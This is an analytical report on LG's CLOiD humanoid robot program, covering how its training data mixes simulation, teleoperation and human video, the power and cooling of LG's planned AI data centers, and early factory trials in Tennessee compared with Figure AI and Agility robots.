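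Cloth is harder to simulate because it has no fixed shape. Many simulators represent a towel as a mesh of points that pull on one another. If the mesh is too stiff, a corner that stands up in simulation will flop over in reality. The towel also touches itself wherever it folds, so small errors in friction can change how the layers slide. Video from Cosmos may look more natural, but it doesn't show how firmly the fingers held the towel. If the cloth passes through a finger in the video, the inverse dynamics model will still produce commands for that impossible movement.

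van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, reports that Goldberg has similar doubts about online video and simulation, because neither captures fine dexterity well enough.

These problems are a reason to mix synthetic data with real recordings. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual formula for training on both:

loss = α × simulation loss + (1 − α) × real loss

Here α is the probability that the next training example comes from simulation. If LG had 90,000 synthetic hours and 10,000 real ones, drawing examples in proportion to the hours would make α 0.9. If LG instead set α to 0.5, the model would train on each real hour nine times as often as on each synthetic hour. The size of the two collections therefore doesn't alone determine how much influence each has.

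*RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) tested models on real robots after training them on real data alone, simulated data alone, equal amounts of both, or five times as much simulated data as real. Moving from equal amounts to the five-to-one mixture raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. ACT, an older method, never completed either task with any mixture, so more data of either type did not make up for the model's limits.

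The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because the rates suggest about ten trials per task, which would make each improvement two more successes. NVIDIA reports a larger effect in its own research, where adding simulated data improved success by an average of 38% even when developers had 400 real demonstrations.

It is less clear why mixing simulated and real data works. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found that a model does best when it represents simulated and real scenes similarly but can still tell them apart. In the panel example, the model should use what it learned in simulation about where to put the hands, but learn from real recordings to press harder.

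### What 100,000 hours amounts to

LG Electronics expects to have 100,000 hours of training data by the end of 2026, counting both factory recordings and data generated with Cosmos. 황 reports a target of about 500,000 hours in total by the end of 2027.

LG describes the 2026 figure as roughly 12 years of data. This assumes recording around the clock, as 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 매디슨 황, LG '로봇 훈련소' 찾았다…클로이드 12년치 데이터 학습*, explains. A fleet of robots would need far less time. If 300 robots each recorded ten hours a day, they would reach the target in:

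100,000 ÷ (300 × 10) ≈ 33 days

The number is therefore less impressive than "12 years" sounds, but recording it all would still take many people. Each teleoperated robot needs an operator, so running 300 robots for ten hours a day would require 300 people at the controls throughout.

LG also started with fewer than 300 robots. If the fleet grew steadily from 100 at the beginning of July to 300 at the end of December, it would average 200 robots over about 125 working days, or 25,000 robot-days. The amount each robot has to record depends on how much of the total data is real.

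| Share of real data | Real hours | Usable recording per robot per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 4 hours |
| 50% | 50,000 | 2 hours |
| 10% | 10,000 | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.4 minutes |

LG has not said which row is closest to the truth. In the last row, it would have generated 99 hours of data for every hour it recorded, and errors in the simulated friction could affect nearly all of the data.

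Most of the 100,000 hours are probably synthetic. If the 60,000 hours planned for release by 2030 are recorded, LG and its partners expect to produce about 15,000 a year for the shared collection. It would be surprising if LG had recorded several times that much on its own in half a year. But LG may be keeping most of its recordings for itself, in which case the shared total is a poor guide to how much it has recorded.

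A robot learns less from 1,000 real hours of carrying the same panel than from 100 hours on each of ten different jobs. LG's public descriptions are of the CLOiD it has already built, which has wheels. If the two-legged version has the same arms and hands, many of the recordings should still be useful, but its body will sway as it walks and its cameras may be at a different height. LG would then need new examples of walking and handling objects at the same time.

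LG is considering selling data later, but improving its own robots comes first. Buyers would presumably ask how much of the data is real rather than generated, so LG may eventually have to publish that figure.

### Learning from videos of people's hands

People can demonstrate a task without a robot, and much faster than a teleoperated robot can. Nvidia based its use of human video in N1.7's training on *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). *EgoScale* used 20,854 hours of video, most of it from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workshops, including the 829 hours that Hoque and colleagues had recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks the hands.

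For each video, software estimated how the camera moved and located 21 points on each hand. It then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The model learned to predict these angles and the movement of the wrist, so it was trained to produce robot-like actions before it controlled a robot.

Zheng and colleagues trained versions of the model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted hand movements in videos it had not trained on. The error followed this formula closely:

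L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours.

| Human video | Error from the formula | Average task completion on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.024 | 30% |
| 20,000 hours | 0.015 | 71% |

Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. Starting from 20,000 hours, the next reduction of that size would take another 20,000 hours, and the one after that 40,000. This trend can't continue forever, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

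The team tested the model on a wheeled humanoid with two seven-jointed arms, much like LG's wheeled CLOiD, but kept its base and torso still. The robot rolled up a shirt, separated and sorted cards, used tongs, unscrewed bottle caps and moved liquid with a syringe. For each task, the team post-trained the model on 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for the shirt. The completion scores include partial credit.

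The team got better results than with human video alone by adding a training stage with 50 hours of footage of people and 4 hours of footage of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. The resulting model's average success rate was 54% higher than that of a model without this earlier training.

After the added stage, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Zheng and colleagues report 88% success, but ten or twenty pass-or-fail trials can't produce that figure, so it is probably an average that gives credit for partly folded shirts. The added stage had also included other folding movements, which made shirt folding easier to learn. The model scored 55% on unscrewing water bottles.

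LG could use a similar method in the Data Factory or in Tennessee. 권 reports that LG wants to turn skilled workers' know-how into training data. Workers could wear a head camera and tracking gloves while they lift panels, and LG would then record a much smaller dataset with CLOiD. But neither video nor gloves that only track position would measure how hard the workers press.

*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) also supports such a mixture. The researchers had eight hours to collect data for stacking two bowls. When they spent half the time recording people and added simulated data, the robot's success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 45 percentage points higher than after eight hours of teleoperation alone. But bowls keep their shape, so the result may not carry over to towels.

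The main thing LG's building can't easily match is the variety of the EgoScale videos, which covered 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects. Even with its furniture rearranged every day, a copy of a home offers much less variety than thousands of real homes.

### What an appliance maker's data can teach

LG argues that it has an advantage in training data. It plans to combine recordings from the Data Factory with data from its factories, logistics operations and appliances around the world. LG Electronics said in *66년 노하우에 AI 결합한 『제조 AI』 스마트팩토리 솔루션 사업* (2024) that it had collected 770 terabytes of manufacturing data in ten years.

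The size of a dataset in terabytes is a poor measure of what a robot can learn from it. A washing machine might record that someone opened the door at 18:42 and chose a 40-degree cotton cycle. Its record would include none of the 420 numbers that CLOiD's two arms need each second at 30 commands a second. Goldberg and Euchner (2026) emphasize in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* that physical work depends on friction and touch, which appliance records don't describe.

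Other data could be more useful. LG has not explained how it will use each type, but there are some obvious possibilities.

| Data | What it could help with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance usage records | When to unload the washing machine | How to take out the clothes |
| Appliance design files | Realistic doors, drawers and buttons in simulation | How wet clothes behave |
| Robot vacuum maps | Room layouts for simulated homes | Most things above the floor |
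| Production records | The order of tasks and common faults | The robot's movements |
| Video of skilled workers | Where to grip and how to move | How hard to press |

The design files may be LG's best advantage. LG can look up the specifications of a washing machine's hinge and latch, while a competitor would have to measure how much force it takes to open the door. If CLOiD often works with LG appliances, accurate simulations of them could save many hours of recording. Household data is harder to use, since customers who let an app monitor their washing machine may not have agreed to help train a robot.

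LG could test how much its appliance data helps by training the same model with and without it, then having both versions unload the same washing machine. It has not published such a comparison. Until it does, the recordings from Yangjae are a better reason to expect progress than the 770 terabytes of appliance data.

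## Building the data centers that train the models

LG plans to build two AI factories, partly to supply the processors it needs to train a model on its recordings. The trial site with Vera Rubin computers is due in the first half of 2027, and the 80-megawatt (MW) site in Cheonan, a city south of Seoul, is due a year later.

Both dates fall after 5 January, so LG can't have used either site to train the robot it will show in Las Vegas. This is only a small handicap, since one processor can be enough to post-train N1.7. Nvidia wrote in June that LG AI Research had already used Blackwell processors, the generation before Vera Rubin, for its EXAONE models.

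LG has not said where the first site will be. One candidate is the first building of LG Uplus's data center in Paju. LG Uplus designed the building with Vera Rubin in mind and expects to finish it in May or June 2027, according to Yun (2026) in *LGU+ to Receive NVIDIA's 11.8 Billion Won 'Verarubin'*. But large technology companies have already booked the whole building, which would leave little room for LG's own tests.

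### Nvidia's design and LG's parts

As Nam explained, DSX, the Nvidia design that LG will follow, treats computing, networking, storage, power and cooling as one system. Data center builders could once put up the building first and choose the servers later, because a rack, a cabinet of servers about two meters tall, drew only 5 to 10 kilowatts (kW). A Vera Rubin rack draws up to 200 kW, so it determines the size of the cables and pipes and the strength of the floor. LG Uplus designed the floors in Paju to carry two tonnes per square meter, four to six times as much as a typical office floor.

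A builder using DSX still has to find much of the equipment, and LG wants its own companies to supply as much of it as possible.

| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Processors and the DSX design |
| LG Electronics | Cooling equipment and designs for prefabricated modules |
| LG Energy Solution | Backup batteries |
| LG CNS | Design, construction and operation |
| LG Uplus | Design and operation, with 27 years of experience running data centers |
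| LS Group (separate from LG) | Power equipment |

### Power delivery

The grid supplies alternating current, but processors run on direct current. A conventional data center converts the supply to direct current to charge its backup batteries, back to alternating current to send it through the building, and to direct current again at the rack. Each conversion turns some of the electricity into heat.

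LG Uplus and LS Electric are developing an 800-volt direct-current distribution system that could remove the second and third of those conversions. If each wasted 2% of the power, removing both would save about 4%. With 50 MW of computers, that is 2 MW, enough for ten more Vera Rubin racks.

The high voltage also reduces the current, which is power divided by voltage. Many AI racks now distribute power internally at about 54 volts.

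- At 54 volts: 200,000 ÷ 54 ≈ 3,700 amperes
- At 800 volts: 200,000 ÷ 800 = 250 amperes

The heat lost in a given cable rises with the square of the current, so for the same power it would be about 220 times as high at 54 volts as at 800. Engineers avoid this loss with very thick copper bars, which take up space and cost money. At 800 volts they can use much less copper.

Direct current is harder to switch off safely, however. When a circuit breaker opens, the current can jump the gap as an arc. Alternating current in South Korea drops to zero 120 times a second, which helps put the arc out. Because direct current doesn't drop to zero in this way, the system needs special breakers.

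LG has limited experience with direct-current systems. In April 2025, LG Electronics agreed with the utility KEPCO and the builder Hanwha to set up a 10 MW data center in which 1 MW would run on direct current. Supplying the whole Cheonan site this way would be a much larger project, and LG has not said it will.

LG Energy Solution's batteries keep the servers running when the grid fails. They would have to deliver about 4.2 megawatt-hours to power 50 megawatts of servers for five minutes while generators start. The company also plans to work with Nvidia on energy storage for 800-volt data centers.

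### Cooling from chip to chiller

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses ends up as heat. The flow needed to carry it away is the heat divided by the coolant's heat capacity and its rise in temperature. For a 200 kW rack and a rise of 10°C, the results are:

| Coolant | Flow needed for one rack |
|---|---|
| Air | About 17 cubic meters a second |
| Water | About 4.8 liters a second |

Vera Rubin needs liquid cooling because blowing 17 cubic meters of air through a cabinet every second would take enormous fans. LG's system removes the heat in three stages.

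1. Liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal plate with internal channels that sits directly on the processor.
2. The warm liquid goes to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which pumps it around the racks. A heat exchanger in the unit passes the heat to a separate water circuit, so dirt from the building's pipes can't clog the cold plates.
3. A chiller cools the building's water and releases the heat outdoors. The chillers LG Electronics makes for Paju can use cold outside air instead of running their compressors, which saves electricity in winter.

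In internal tests, LG Uplus measured energy efficiency about 24% higher than with air cooling, according to *LG Uplus eyes 5 trillion won in AI data center deals* (Cha, 2026). The saving in Cheonan would depend on the weather and the servers.

In July 2026 Nvidia certified LG's 600 kW CDU, which can cool three Vera Rubin racks at full power. LG Electronics (2026) announced that the unit met more than 100 criteria for cooling performance, reliability and continued operation after a failure. Continued operation matters most to an operator, because a processor can overheat within seconds if the liquid stops flowing. LG designed the unit to hold the temperature to within 0.25°C and to detect leaks.

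LG also tests the complete cooling system, from simulated chip heat to the chiller, at a site in Pyeongtaek. The system can fail even when each part works. If thousands of processors finish a calculation at once, the heat drops suddenly and the chiller has to slow down without letting the water get too cold.

The certification is the best outside evidence for any LG product in the data center plan, since Nvidia would have to deal with the overheated processors if the unit didn't work. But it covers only the 600 kW model. In July LG Electronics still had to get its 1, 2.5 and 4 MW units certified, and a site the size of Cheonan would be simpler to build with these larger units. On 27 September the company also became a "Preferred" partner for power and cooling in Nvidia's partner program (김, 2026, *LG전자, 엔비디아 '냉각 파트너' 됐다… MW급 AI 데이터센터 수주전 탄력*). The listing is not an order, but it may bring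 LG inquiries because Nvidia uses the program to point customers to suppliers it has checked.

### Prefabricated modules and the 2028 date

LG plans to build the servers, cooling and power equipment into modules at a factory and assemble them in Cheonan. Workers can prepare the ground while others make the modules and test much of the equipment at the factory. 박 reported that LG expects this to shorten construction by 20% or more.

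A 20% cut would probably not be enough to meet the date. Jung Suk-kyung, who heads LG Uplus's AI data center business, told reporters that a data center takes three to four years to build, while server models change almost every year.

| | Three-year project | Four-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time | 36 months | 48 months |
| With a 20% cut | 29 months | 38 months |
| Cut needed to finish in 22 months | 39% | 54% |

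LG's August announcement came about 22 months before the end of June 2028. LG could still finish on time if it started planning well before August, already has a suitable building, or opens only part of the site at first. Jung's figure may also include design and permits, which prefabrication speeds up less than it speeds up construction.

The standard design for such a site is also unfinished. On 4 September, LG Uplus signed a memorandum on prefabricated data centers with GS Engineering & Construction and three other design and building companies (Financial News, 2026). They plan to develop a standard for sites of around 100 MW, according to *LG Uplus Accelerates Construction of AI Data Centers… Launches PMDC Alliance* (Lee, 2026). That is close to the capacity of the Cheonan site, but LG has not linked the two projects.

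LG CNS's smaller module, the AI Box, is a container that holds up to 576 graphics processors. LG CNS plans to combine about 50 AI Boxes on a site in Busan, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS Unveils First "AI Box" in Busan*. A company can open such a site a few containers at a time and put newer processors in the later ones, which would help with the problem Jung described.

### How many processors 80 megawatts can run

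LG called Cheonan an "80 MW scale" AI factory without saying whether this is the total power or only the power for the computers. LG Uplus describes Paju as a 200 MW site, which is 57% more than the 127.7 MW that goes to the servers. The rest is available for cooling, conversion losses and other equipment. Since LG Uplus counts total power in Paju, LG probably does the same for Cheonan.

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 graphics processors. If every rack draws the full 200 kW, the number of racks is the power used for computing divided by 0.2 MW. If all the heat from those racks goes into the liquid, each CDU serves three racks. The second row of the table assumes a more efficient site, where total power is 25% higher than the power used for computing.

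| Meaning of 80 MW | Computing power | Racks | Graphics processors | 600 kW CDUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, with the same overhead as Paju | 51 MW | 255 | 18,360 | 85 |
| Total, with a 25% overhead | 64 MW | 320 | 23,040 | 107 |
| Computing power only | 80 MW | 400 | 28,800 | 134 |

The rack counts, at 200 kW each, are upper limits because storage and networking equipment outside the racks also needs power. The CDU counts don't include spares. With one spare for every ten units, the site in the first row would need 94 CDUs. The same site could run on thirteen 4 MW units plus spares, which is why the larger models matter to LG.

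LG Uplus similarly estimates that 200 MW at Paju will power about 70,000 of Nvidia's older GB200 processors. That works out to 1.8 kW of computing power for each, compared with 2.8 kW for Vera Rubin. A site with a given power capacity therefore holds fewer of the new processors, although each does more work.

Cheonan would be small beside the largest AI data centers. Its 80 MW would be 8% of the capacity of the one-gigawatt site Meta planned to open in Ohio in 2026. Even in South Korea, the internet company Naver has larger plans based on DSX. It intends to start with 55 MW in Sejong in 2027, reach 200 MW by 2028 and later expand to a gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026).

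### Training LG's own robots

For robot models, though, 80 MW is a lot. Training Nvidia's SONIC controller took 9,000 processor-hours, which would be about half an hour if the work were spread perfectly over 18,360 processors. Training a model to predict video, as GR00T 2 does, takes far more computing, and so does generating synthetic data with Cosmos. But LG would need a very ambitious robot program to use Cheonan's full capacity all year.

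LG probably doesn't intend to use the whole Cheonan data center for robotics. In June, NVIDIA listed robotics, self-driving technology and cloud services among the uses of LG's AI factory. LG could train its robot models on part of the site and rent out the rest. The site's size is therefore a poor guide to how much LG is investing in its own robot foundation model. A delay there wouldn't necessarily hold the robot back either, since LG could rent processors elsewhere.

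### Selling data centers to others

LG's second aim is to sell the finished package to large technology companies, which are to inspect the first site before they buy, according to *Koo Kwang-mo and Jensen Huang's 'Pork Belly Dinner'* (Kim, 2026). No company has publicly agreed to buy a package based on DSX, but LG has sold several of the parts.

Cooling has the most customers. LG Electronics has won orders for a large data center in North America and one in Jakarta, Indonesia. According to 서 (2026), in *美 공장까지 띄운 LG전자…AI 냉각 '조 단위 수주' 채비*, by early October the company was close to concluding talks on supplying chillers to large North American technology companies and had chosen Virginia for its first chiller plant in the United States. The article put the possible orders in the trillions of won, or at least several hundred million dollars. The choice of a factory site suggests that LG expects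 to sell the chillers, but the talks could still fail.

LG CNS won a contract to build a complete 30 MW data center in Jakarta for about 100 billion won and planned to finish it by the end of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS Wins Overseas AI Data Center Project*. The project uses design, cooling and batteries from LG companies, making it the closest example of the package LG wants to sell. LG had announced the project by November 2025, well before the memorandum with Nvidia, so it is evidence that LG can sell data centers, but not that customers want the DSX version.

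LG CNS is also installing direct-to-chip liquid cooling with Naver Cloud at a data center in Samsong, according to Financial News' *LG CNS Introduces Next-Generation Liquid Cooling at Samsong Data Center* (2026). Naver could therefore buy LG's equipment while competing with it to rent out processors.

LG Uplus sells space, power and cooling in Paju to customers who bring their own servers. It wants to win 5 trillion won in orders by 2030 and expand its AI data centers to at least 600 MW. The first Paju building is fully booked, which makes these targets more believable, but renting out a building near Seoul is a different business from persuading an American company to buy a finished data center from LG.

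### Money, permits and electricity for Cheonan

LG has not published a budget for Cheonan, but another project in the same province gives a rough idea of the cost. *충남 당진에 AI 데이터센터 건립...1조2405억 원 투입* (오, 2026) reports that a company agreed in September to build a 100 MW AI data center in Dangjin for 1.24 trillion won. At the same price per megawatt, Cheonan would cost about 1 trillion won.

That probably excludes most of the servers. Yun cited a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million, or 11.8 billion won, for a single Vera Rubin rack. The 255 racks in the first row of the estimate would cost about $2 billion, or 3 trillion won, three times as much as the building and its equipment. LG could avoid much of this expense if customers brought their own servers, as they do in Paju, but it would then have fewer processors for its robots.

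The evidence of financing is firmer for Paju, where LG Uplus is investing more money, according to w.media's *LG Uplus to invest additional US$ 910 million for Paju AIDC expansion*. LG Uplus has had a construction site there since before the memorandum, with a nearby substation to supply the electricity.

LG's August announcement included no address, building permit or grid connection for the Cheonan data center. On 10 September the province signed investment agreements with 27 companies. *27개 기업이 충남에 1조5303억원 쏜다…1811명 새 일자리* (정, 2026) lists Cheonan projects in car electronics, chemicals, display materials and batteries, but no LG data center. Its absence is weak evidence of a delay, because LG may already own the land or plan to sign a separate agreement.

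The grid connection could be the hardest part to speed up. LG can have modules made in a factory while it prepares the site, but it depends on KEPCO for electricity, and a new line or substation can take years. With less than two years left, a power supply agreement would be stronger evidence that Cheonan will open on time than another prefabrication partnership.

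## Testing the wheeled robot in the Tennessee factory

The wheeled CLOiD has started on two simple jobs at LG Electronics' laundry appliance plant in Clarksville, Tennessee, about an hour northwest of Nashville. LG can run these trials without either data center.

### The Clarksville plant

LG Electronics began making washing machines in Clarksville in November 2018 and added dryers in 2022. The plant can now make 1.55 million washing machines and 700,000 dryers a year, more than four times its 2019 capacity, according to *LG Electronics' Tennessee plant tops 10 mil. units in cumulative production* (Nam, 2026). The plant has more than 300 industrial robots and an automation rate of 70%, the highest of any LG Electronics factory. LG has not explained how it calculates that rate, which could refer to tasks, machines or working hours.

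The robot count probably includes vehicles. In *Inside LG's Smart Factory*, Weber reported 130 robot arms and 200 mobile robots, a total of 330. The mobile robots navigate by scanning 20,000 QR codes on the floor and bring carts of parts to the assembly lines. The arms weld, paint, drive screws and inspect. More than 900 people worked at the plant when Weber visited, and machines did 65% of the fastening.

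CLOiD therefore has to compete with ordinary automation as well as with people. Charles Lonergan, who manages manufacturing at the plant, told Weber that the robot arms mainly handle bulky parts and parts with sharp edges. A washing machine's top panel is a wide piece of sheet metal, so an arm with suction cups could probably lift it too. If people still carry the panels, there may be a good reason, such as a lack of space or too many models. Scimeca's *Robots Rule LG's Clarksville Plant* lists knowing what not to automate as one key to success.

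### Which robot does which job

LG decided before the summer to try CLOiD in factories first and homes later. A home robot has to be more polished and meet more regulations than a factory robot, according to *LG전자 클로이드, 집보다 공장 먼저 간다* (2026), a June report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. LG was then considering a trial at a factory in South Korea, possibly by the end of the year, and wanted the robot to start with carrying materials rather than complex assembly.

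Since then LG has described several robots doing similar work, which makes it easy to credit CLOiD with too much.

| Robot | Job | Place | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled CLOiD | Carrying washing machine top panels | Clarksville | Proof of concept, mid-November |
| Wheeled CLOiD | Aligning and loading drain pumps | Clarksville | Proof of concept, mid-November |
| CLOiD | Picking up bags and similar items | A factory LG has not named | LG was preparing the test on 25 November |
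| Robot taught by teleoperation | Hanging top panels on paint-line hooks | Not named | LG says the robot can do it |
| Mobile robot with an arm | Finding and collecting bags of waste | Not named | LG says the robot can do it |

진 (2026), in *LG 테네시 공장, 세탁기 1000만대 생산…휴머노이드 '클로이드'도 투입*, called both of CLOiD's jobs in Clarksville proofs of concept. A proof of concept tests whether a robot can do a job at all. The factory doesn't have to rely on the robot, and someone can stand beside it the whole time.

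Reports differ on when these trials began. On 14 August, 박 wrote that LG would run them before the end of the year. In December, Nam wrote that they had been running since August, which would mean LG started them within about two weeks of announcing them. But in mid-November, Nam and 진 had both written that CLOiD had joined the plant "recently", which fits poorly with a start three months earlier.

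The August date may refer to Seoul, where CLOiD was already practicing in a copy of the Tennessee line. Or a first robot may have arrived in Clarksville in late August without LG mentioning it until November. Either way, CLOiD was in the plant by mid-November, so LG has kept its promise to start in 2026.

The bag-picking test is a separate job, so it doesn't contradict this. Jeong Dae-hwa, who heads LG Electronics' production engineering institute, discussed the test at a semiconductor forum on 25 November. According to 권, he also showed a video of CLOiD putting laundry into a washing machine.

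Jeong's most advanced example was the panel-hanging robot. Before painting, someone has to hang each top panel on a hook that carries it through the paint line. LG taught a robot foundation model this movement by teleoperation. Jeong said the robot costs less to install and takes up less space than conventional equipment.

This job is harder than putting a panel on a table if the hook keeps moving while the robot works. If the hook moved at 5 cm a second, it would travel 6.5 cm during one of GR00T N1.7's 1.3-second action chunks. The robot would have to make a new prediction partway through the chunk or learn to aim ahead of the hook.

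Kwon didn't identify the panel-hanging robot as CLOiD or name the model it used. The robot's success is evidence that LG can teach a robot a factory task by teleoperation, but not that CLOiD's hands are good enough. The test fits the plan Jeon described to the National Assembly seminar in September. He said LG would start with factory jobs people find hard, such as painting, and test the robots in its own plants before offering them to other companies.

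### What to measure

A video of CLOiD carrying a panel shows that it can do the job once. A factory manager would also want to know how often it succeeds, how long each attempt takes, how often a person has to help, how long the robot runs between breakdowns, and what it costs compared with ordinary automation. LG has published none of these figures for CLOiD in Tennessee, nor has it said how many of the robots are there.

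**Success per attempt.** Suppose the plant runs for 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. At full capacity, it finishes a washing machine every:

4,000 × 3,600 ÷ 1,550,000 ≈ 9.3 seconds

That is about 388 an hour. If one station handled all the top panels and succeeded 98% of the time, it would fail about eight times an hour, or 62 times in a shift.

The plant splits the work between two assembly lines, one for front-loading machines and one for top-loading ones. Yong Park, who runs the plant, told Weber that it makes a washing machine every 13 seconds. If each line runs at that pace, a robot serving one line would handle 277 panels an hour and fail five or six times.

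**Cycle time.** If CLOiD takes 20 seconds to move a panel and return for the next, LG would need two robots for a line that runs at 13 seconds, or three for the whole plant at 9.3 seconds. Robots often make fewer mistakes when they move slowly, so a success rate means little unless LG also gives the speed from the same test.

Not every failure requires human intervention. If CLOiD detects that it has missed a panel and tries again with the same 98% chance of success, both attempts fail only 0.04% of the time. At 388 panels an hour, someone would have to step in about once every six and a half hours instead of about eight times an hour.

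This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which often isn't true. For example, a film of oil that made the panel slip once will probably make it slip again. Counting the interventions is safer than estimating them from the success rate. The count should include help from a remote operator, which visitors to the factory wouldn't see.

How much an intervention matters depends on the job. If CLOiD loads drain pumps into a tray that always has 20 in reserve, a line that uses one every 13 seconds can keep running for more than four minutes while someone fixes the problem. If the robot puts panels directly onto the machines, the line may have to stop within seconds.

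**Time between breakdowns.** A robot that runs for 40 hours and then needs two hours of repairs is available 95% of the time:

40 ÷ (40 + 2) ≈ 0.95

Over 4,000 hours a year, the robot would need about 95 repairs, so the plant would need a technician nearby and probably a spare robot.

Jeong gave a price for LG's automation projects, but not for CLOiD. Automating combined jobs, such as feeding in parts and removing the empty boxes, now costs 60 to 70 million won (roughly $40,000 to $50,000), down from several hundred million won.

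If a $45,000 robot lasts five years at 4,000 hours a year, its purchase price comes to $2.25 an hour. If it fails eight times an hour, and each failure takes two minutes to fix by a worker who costs the company $30 an hour, the fixes cost $8 an hour, more than three times as much as the robot. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99.8% would cut this to 80 cents an hour. On these assumptions, LG would gain far more from making the robot more reliable than from halving its price.

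### How many attempts support a claim

A robot that succeeds ten times out of ten may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, because a robot with that failure rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. When there have been no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit well, unless there are very few attempts.

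| Successes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Time needed at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 3 minutes |
| 50 | 6% | 17 minutes |
| 149 | 2% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

University researchers usually stop at ten or twenty attempts because someone has to reset the scene every time. In a factory, the next panel arrives anyway. CLOiD could make 3,000 attempts in little more than two shifts, so if it works well, LG could soon have enough data to support a strong claim.

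Most real tests include some failures, which makes the estimate less certain. If CLOiD moved 294 of 300 panels, its measured failure rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. A line with 277 panels an hour would have five or six failures an hour at 2% and about eleven at 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the work, which three hundred identical white panels from one cart on one morning would not be. Weber found that the plant makes two sizes of front-loading machines and three sizes of top-loading ones, in colors including black, silver and white. Shiny or dark panels may be harder for the robot's cameras to find. A good test would cover all the models and both shifts, and LG would set the number of attempts in advance so that it couldn't stop after a lucky run.

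### Results from other factories

Two American companies, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, have published more than LG about their humanoids at work. Both use robots with legs.

Figure AI tested its Figure 02 at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and put them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two robots took part. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

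The company set three targets, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*:

- complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles
- need no human interventions during a shift

It did not publish how often the robots met them, but the totals give some idea of the speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, and 1,250 hours divided by 30,000 is 150 seconds per cycle, much slower than the 84-second target. The robots may have spent part of the time waiting for the line, or worked slowly in the early months. Each cycle would also appear longer than it was if the 1,250 hours are the sum for two robots working side by side.

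The second and third targets are hard to meet together. At 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 428 cycles, so a robot with a 99% success rate would load parts wrongly about four times. To get through the shift without help, it would have to detect and correct those mistakes itself.

Figure AI disclosed that its most common hardware failure was in the forearm, where motors, wiring and a circuit board had to fit into a small space that was difficult to cool. The company removed the board and the moving cables in its next robot, Figure 03. LG should watch for the same problem, since CLOiD's arms already had heat problems while folding towels.

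BMW went on to a second project, which is better evidence than the totals because a customer has less reason than a supplier to continue with a robot that doesn't work. Figure 03 is to take unsorted parts out of large containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. But BMW chose a new job for the new robot and did not announce that a humanoid would keep loading sheet metal.

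Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic boxes for goods) at a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*. The count began in June 2024, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026). If it covers about a year and a half, Digit moved roughly 250 totes per working day. That is a modest pace of one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift, and each robot moved fewer if several shared the work.

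Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company signed a commercial agreement for Digit robots after a pilot, Agility Robotics (2026) announced in February. Seven of the robots were to fetch bins of parts at Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, according to The Logic (2026). Toyota pays for the robots as a service instead of buying them, which reduces its risk because it can probably end the service if they disappoint. The agreement still suggests that Digit did well enough in the pilot for Toyota to pay for more.

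| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO | Digit at Toyota Canada | CLOiD at LG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Loading sheet metal | Moving totes | Fetching bins of parts | Carrying panels, loading pumps |
| Number of robots | 2 | Not stated | 7 planned | Not stated |
| Work completed | Over 90,000 parts | Over 100,000 totes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Running time | Over 1,250 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
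| Measured success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Customer | Outside company | Outside company | Outside company | LG itself |

LG, like the other companies, has not published a measured success rate. But Figure AI and Agility at least have customers who were free to turn their robots down. LG is testing its own robot in its own factory, and it might continue for the training data even if CLOiD saved no money. An order from another manufacturer would be stronger evidence, but 황 reported in November that paid trials for outside customers were a medium- to long-term aim.

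### Robots shaped by the task

Jeong argues that an industrial robot should combine the functions its task requires and doesn't need to look like a person. LG's waste collector, for example, has wheels to reach the bags, sensors to find them and one arm to pick them up. A second arm, a head or ten fingers would add to the cost and give technicians more parts to repair.

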